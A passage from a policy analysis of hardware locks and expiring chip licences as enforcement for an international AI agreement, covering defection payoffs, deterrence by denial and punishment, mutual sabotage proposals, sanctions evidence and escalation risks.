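The published and correct conditions agree only when *U(W)* is 2. At 1.5, the published condition requires a 67 per cent risk of catastrophe and the correct one only 33 per cent, so the agreement is more stable than the published condition implies. At 4, the published condition requires 25 per cent and the correct one 75 per cent. A state that valued winning that highly and put the risk at 30 per cent would defect if it had more than a 36 per cent chance of winning, although under the published condition it would always cooperate.

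The inputs are guesses. Aarne and Petrie set *U(W)* at 1.5 as a compromise between two kinds of state. It is near 1 for states that want little beyond what they have, and could be anywhere from 2 to 10 for states that value every extra resource equally. They base the 10 per cent partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They went above 5 per cent because the researchers were not asked to assume an uncontrolled race.

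They also acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to a rival than be destroyed. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on *P(W|D)* falls from 74 to 68 per cent, so defection becomes somewhat more tempting.

### Adding a lock and an open exit

In the original model, a defector gains its lead before anyone notices. A state that withdraws openly has no secret head start, so its chance of winning depends on how soon it can begin training compared with the others. A lock would lower that chance by delaying its training.

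Suppose a state has an 80 per cent chance of winning if it leaves with working chips. Leaving is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, so it leaves. If the lock reduces that chance to 60 per cent, leaving is worth 0.81 and it stays. The 20-point reduction is an assumption, because nobody has measured how a months-long delay affects the outcome of an AI race.

The prospect of losing ordinary computing can also keep the state in the agreement. If losing its AI services would lower its payoff by 0.1, leaving is worth 0.98 even with an 80 per cent chance of winning, so the state narrowly prefers to stay.

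A state may also leave because it expects its rival to leave first. With the same values, suppose each state would have the same chance of winning if it left first. The state compares the value of leaving now with the value of waiting and risking that its rival leaves first.

| Chance of winning for whoever leaves first | Value of leaving first | Suspicion at which a state leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
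| 50 per cent | 0.68 | Never |
| 55 per cent | 0.74 | 66 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 0.81 | 41 per cent |
| 65 per cent | 0.88 | 23 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 0.95 | 9 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 1.08 | Leaves anyway |

The last column shows how likely the rival must be to leave before the state does better by leaving first. If the state has a 70 per cent chance of winning, that threshold is only 9 per cent. If locks on both sides cut its chance of winning to 55 per cent, the state does better to stay unless it thinks its rival is more likely than not to leave. This may be the best argument for locks, because rivals will always suspect each other to some degree.

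A lock could also encourage withdrawal by making the race less dangerous. If it slowed the race and reduced *P(doom)* from 10 to 4 per cent, leaving with a 70 per cent chance of winning would be worth 1.01 instead of 0.95. A lock therefore deters withdrawal only if it cuts the leaver's chance of winning by enough to outweigh any safety it adds to the race.

### When the others can respond at once

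Aarne and Petrie conclude that a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable than a ruleset. Under a ruleset, the other states' chips stay bound by the rules after one state has defeated its own locks. Under verification alone, the other states can respond to a defection immediately, which keeps the defector's chance of winning close to one half.

In the example above, suppose the state has a 60 per cent chance of winning if the locks hold, and an 80 per cent chance if it defeats them but the others can free their own chips too. It then leaves only if it believes it has more than about a 70 per cent chance of defeating the locks. If the others stay locked and its chance of winning after defeating the locks rises to 95 per cent, that threshold falls to about 40 per cent.

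A ruleset enforced by hardware does better than verification alone if a few hours of forbidden computing would be enough to do catastrophic damage or gain a decisive advantage. The other states could not respond in that time, so the hardware would have to prevent the violation. Aarne and Petrie didn't find this scenario particularly plausible in April 2025. They fear a sudden race under verification alone, but such a race would raise *P(doom)*, which might discourage states from starting it.

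Their preference for verification assumes that the remaining parties are willing to race. The parties to an agreement like MIRI's may not be, because they aim to halt development everywhere. If they refuse to restart, the departing state has no competitor and its chance of winning approaches 100 per cent. Leaving is then worth 1.35 unless the state puts the risk of catastrophe above one third. Locks are therefore most useful to states that do not want to respond to a departure by training dangerous models themselves.

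### Denial and punishment

A threat can deter a government by convincing it that an action will fail (*deterrence by denial*) or that the action will do it more harm than good (*deterrence by punishment*). A hardware lock on training deters by denial, because the state does not get the model it left the agreement to build. Shutting down the state's ordinary AI services too adds a punishment.

Karl Mueller of RAND applies the distinction between denial and punishment to attacks on AI projects in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Measures that deny success are mostly in place before a crisis, so the opponent does not have to guess whether anyone will carry out a threat. A licence that expires by itself has the same advantage. Punishment requires a decision during the crisis, and the opponent may doubt that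 a government will take it if retaliation would seriously harm its own country.

Mueller notes that denial works poorly when a state has little to lose by trying. A government that could leave, spend a year attacking the locks and return on its old terms would risk very little. The agreement should therefore let states return, but on stricter terms, such as extra inspections.

Timing is another reason to prefer denial. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse argue that AI could do so much damage that penalties afterwards would be useless, so the hardware has to prevent violations. Refusing a licence is also milder than the cyber operations and hardware seizures that the MIRI Technical Governance Team would allow against a forbidden project. It could delay the project before anyone had to consider those measures, and the parties could reverse it with a signature if the state rejoined the agreement.

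James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, questions how much a state could gain by winning. In his chapter of the same collection, he argues that advanced AI would not let anyone safely conquer a country with well-protected nuclear forces. If governments believed this, *U(W)* would be closer to 1. If it were 1.1 and the risk of catastrophe were 10 per cent, a state would stay even if leaving guaranteed victory. But Fearon's argument also implies a limit to what a shutdown can achieve. He says a nuclear state can answer coercion over something important enough by raising the risk of nuclear war, and it could do so to get its chips back.

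### Mutual sabotage as the alternative

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a deterrent that needs no hardware locks, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state came close to a dominant form of AI, its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project, using methods that range from secret interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected the others to carry out the threat.

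Some of the objections to MAIM are weaker against an exit lock. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, say that AI has no clear red line, since capabilities improve by small steps and rivals may not see them. A notice of withdrawal is a much clearer event. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on states observing each other's progress, and that this is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. The remaining parties can let a licence expire without knowing how good the departing state's models are.

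In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He fears a "hair-trigger" balance in which each side watches the other with near paranoia. Locks already inside the chips would remove the need to reach so many targets, at least for the chips that have them.

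| | Licence expires | Sabotage | Military strike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers it | Withdrawal or a missed renewal | A judgement about a rival's progress | A judgement about a rival's progress |
| Can the parties reverse it? | Yes, by signing | Sometimes | No |
| Does it affect unlocked chips? | No | Yes, if the attacker can find them | Yes, if the attacker can find them |
| Does the target have to consent beforehand? | Yes | No | No |

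Another objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues, is that a state threatened with sabotage has nothing to lose by continuing its AI project, because it would also lose the project by stopping. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat would still help, because a determined state would have to spend resources on protection and might choose less dangerous methods. An exit lock answers the objection more directly by giving a member something to lose, since it keeps its permitted computing only while it stays in the agreement.

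Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that most of the danger comes from the race and would exist without MAIM. They see sabotage threats as a way to push states towards verified agreements, and say that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement. On that view, locks could eventually replace some of the threats. Until then, sabotage has the advantage that the target does not have to install anything.

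Hardware locks and embedded monitoring may become less effective over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that a deterrence regime would be temporary because hardware and algorithms keep improving. For the same reason, a state that left the agreement would need fewer unlocked chips each year to reach the same AI capability.

Mazarr prefers to avoid such threats. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each keeps up with the other's progress and protects its infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience over restricting the pace of AI. Resilience would help an agreement too, because a state would gain less by leaving if its neighbours could withstand whatever it built. But it would offer much less protection against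 an AI system that nobody could control.

### Preparing to leave and hurrying to finish

The threat of a shutdown gives a government that might one day want to withdraw a reason to hide chips, build factories and study the locks while it is still a member. Its rivals may notice some of this and conclude that it has already decided to leave. They might then tighten the government's licences, which would confirm its fear that the locks were always meant to be used against it.

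A state with some time left on its licences also has a reason to hurry. Japan was in a similar position in 1941, when the United States, which had supplied about four fifths of its oil, cut it off. Japan's reserves would last roughly two years, and its leaders chose to fight while they still had fuel. Mueller uses their decision as an example of how desperation can lead a state into a disastrous war. A government with 30 days left on its licences would have much less time, although using them up on a training run is far less violent than starting a war.

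The remaining parties would be under pressure too. If they thought the departing state could finish its model in those 30 days, sabotage or a strike would be useful only before it did. Short licences and rulesets would reduce this danger as well as the risk of breakout, because neither side would have a final period in which it could gain by acting quickly.

### Why the two sides might not settle

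A settlement would usually be better for everyone than a shutdown followed by retaliation. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why rational states sometimes fail to settle, and two of his explanations apply here.

His first explanation is that states have *private information* and reasons to misrepresent it. Before the war of 1904, Russia thought Japan was too weak to attack. Japan knew its forces were better than Russia believed, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. A departing state that had found a flaw in the locks would have the same problem. If it demonstrated the flaw, the others could fix it while the state was still installing updates. So it would keep quiet, and the others might threaten a shutdown that it already knew would fail.

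Simply announcing a threat would not help much either. Fearon shows that when a government loses nothing by making a statement, the other side has little reason to believe it. A government planning to leave might assume the approvers were bluffing, especially if they had customers or allies in its territory.

Fearon's other explanation is a *commitment problem*, which arises when two sides want the same deal but cannot trust each other to keep it. He compares it to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff to protect them, neither can safely rely on the other's promise. The departing state might promise to use its chips only for hospitals, and the others to keep renewing the licences, but each would be tempted to break its promise once the other side was weaker.

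Powell (2006) argues that the commitment problems Fearon describes are all caused by large, rapid shifts in power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it. A lock slows the shift in power that a departing state hopes to bring about by training AI. But if all the state's chips stop on the same day, the shutdown causes a large, rapid shift in power against that state. This could lead its government to retaliate early, while its armed forces and economy are still working normally.

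### Mistaking a shutdown for an attack

If thousands of chips stop, the government that owns them may not immediately know why. The cause could be an expired licence, a software fault or the first stage of a cyberattack. Fearon's 2025 chapter describes a similar uncertainty in military systems, where commanders may be unable to tell an enemy's interference from their own errors. He thinks this could discourage both sides from starting complicated operations. The same uncertainty could also make a government fear that an attack had begun if the chips that stopped supported its air defences.

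Wildeford and Delaney argue that sabotage could be too risky to threaten, because the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The same reasoning applies to a disabling command that affects military systems. An expiring licence is easier to recognise if both sides know the expiry date beforehand, so the parties should publish that date and keep a line of communication open when it arrives.

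### Retaliation through minerals, cyber operations and force

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain that when most traffic in an economic network passes through a few hubs, the state that controls them can watch what others do or cut them off. For example, the payments network SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks in 2012 under European rules and American pressure. An exit lock would deliberately create another such hub, controlled by the approvers.

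Other states control different hubs. In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare-earth metals and magnets containing them. Some car factories had to stop production within about two months. The United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China in late May and lifted the restrictions in early July, as part of a deal that also covered rare earths. Both governments found that they could hurt each other quickly, and both had a reason to settle.

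China could retaliate the same way if the other parties locked its chips, and the United States could restrict software or payments. Most smaller countries have nothing comparable to withhold, so a lock would provoke the most retaliation from the states whose departure would matter most.

A state could also reply with cyber operations, including attempts to steal the signing keys or shut down other countries' data centres. Mueller warns that a like-for-like response may not deter a state that is behind in AI, because it would gladly lose its own project if its rival lost a better one. If the agreement lets each approver freeze everyone's chips, a departing state could halt both projects without attacking anything.

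War seems much less likely than economic retaliation. Mueller thinks large wars between great powers will remain the easiest kind of conflict to deter, because the damage they would do is so obvious. Smaller actions are harder to deter and can escalate.

### What sanctions have achieved

The closest evidence on cutting off a state comes from economic sanctions. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues judged 70 of 204 sanctions episodes since the First World War, or 34 per cent, at least partly successful. Sanctions worked in 51 per cent of the cases that sought a modest change of policy, but in only 31 per cent of those meant to weaken a country's military power. Giving up a frontier AI programme would be a major concession, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

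Even that success rate may be too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape re-examined an earlier edition of the same data, which counted 40 successes in 115 cases. He accepted only five of the 40, and he thought military force had decided the result in 18 of the others.

These figures mostly describe sanctions that governments actually imposed. When a state gives in to the threat alone, the sanctions never take effect and the success is easy to miss. Daniel Drezner (2003) tested this in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, using American attempts at coercion, and found that disputes that ended at the threat stage produced larger concessions than those in which the United States imposed sanctions.

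A hardware lock may have most of its effect before anyone uses it, by deterring states from leaving. States that leave anyway will tend to be those that have already accepted the consequences or think they can avoid them, so a shutdown is unlikely to bring many of them back. Once a state has left, the lock is useful mainly for delaying its AI development.

In his earlier book *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Drezner argued that states concede less to adversaries than to allies because they worry that giving in will weaken them in the next dispute. An AI agreement between the United States and China would be an agreement between adversaries. But sanctions cause economic damage and leave the government to decide what to do, whereas a working lock prevents the training run whatever the government decides. The poor record of sanctions is therefore stronger evidence against punishment than against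 denial.

### Designs that would make escalation less likely

Automatic expiry is usually safer than a shutdown that the parties must decide on, because nobody has to issue a threat during the crisis and the departing state knows in advance when its chips will stop. A discretionary shutdown lets the parties spare a state that left for a harmless reason, but it also encourages bluffing and lobbying. The parties could keep some discretion by letting licences expire automatically and voting only on whether to restore them, though they would still need a way to correct errors quickly.

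A partial shutdown that stops only forbidden training still prevents that training but removes most of the punishment for leaving. In the earlier example, losing ordinary AI services added 0.1 to the cost of leaving, which mattered only when the state was close to indifferent between staying and leaving. Total shutdown may be necessary if the chips cannot distinguish training from other work, but it gives the withdrawing state a much stronger reason to retaliate. It also punishes a state that left over the burden of inspections as harshly as one that left to build a dangerous model.

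A mutual shutdown is less threatening to a departing state than a one-sided one, because no rival can move ahead while the state's chips are locked. But the remaining members also lose their computing power, so the departing state may doubt that they will tolerate the shutdown for long. A one-sided shutdown is easier to sustain.

As a compromise, the remaining parties could lock the departing state's chips but keep the training limits on their own. The departing state could then see that they wanted to stop a race rather than win one. Mueller says that reassurance depends more on actions than on words. Limits built into the remaining parties' chips would therefore be more convincing than a promise. The drawback is that if the departing state defeats its locks, the others would be slow to respond, which Aarne and Petrie warn about.

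Sparing essential services protects civilians and makes a government less likely to mistake the shutdown for an attack. The parties might also exempt systems that control nuclear weapons or warn of missile attacks, since a few hours of confusion in those systems could be more dangerous than the computing power the exemption would leave running.

Even a well-designed shutdown could do more harm than good if the withdrawing state has enough unlocked chips elsewhere. The state would finish its training run on those chips, and the lock would only have cut off its ordinary services and given it a grievance. Before letting a licence expire, the remaining parties would therefore need a reasonable estimate of how many chips the state has hidden and how many more its factories could make.
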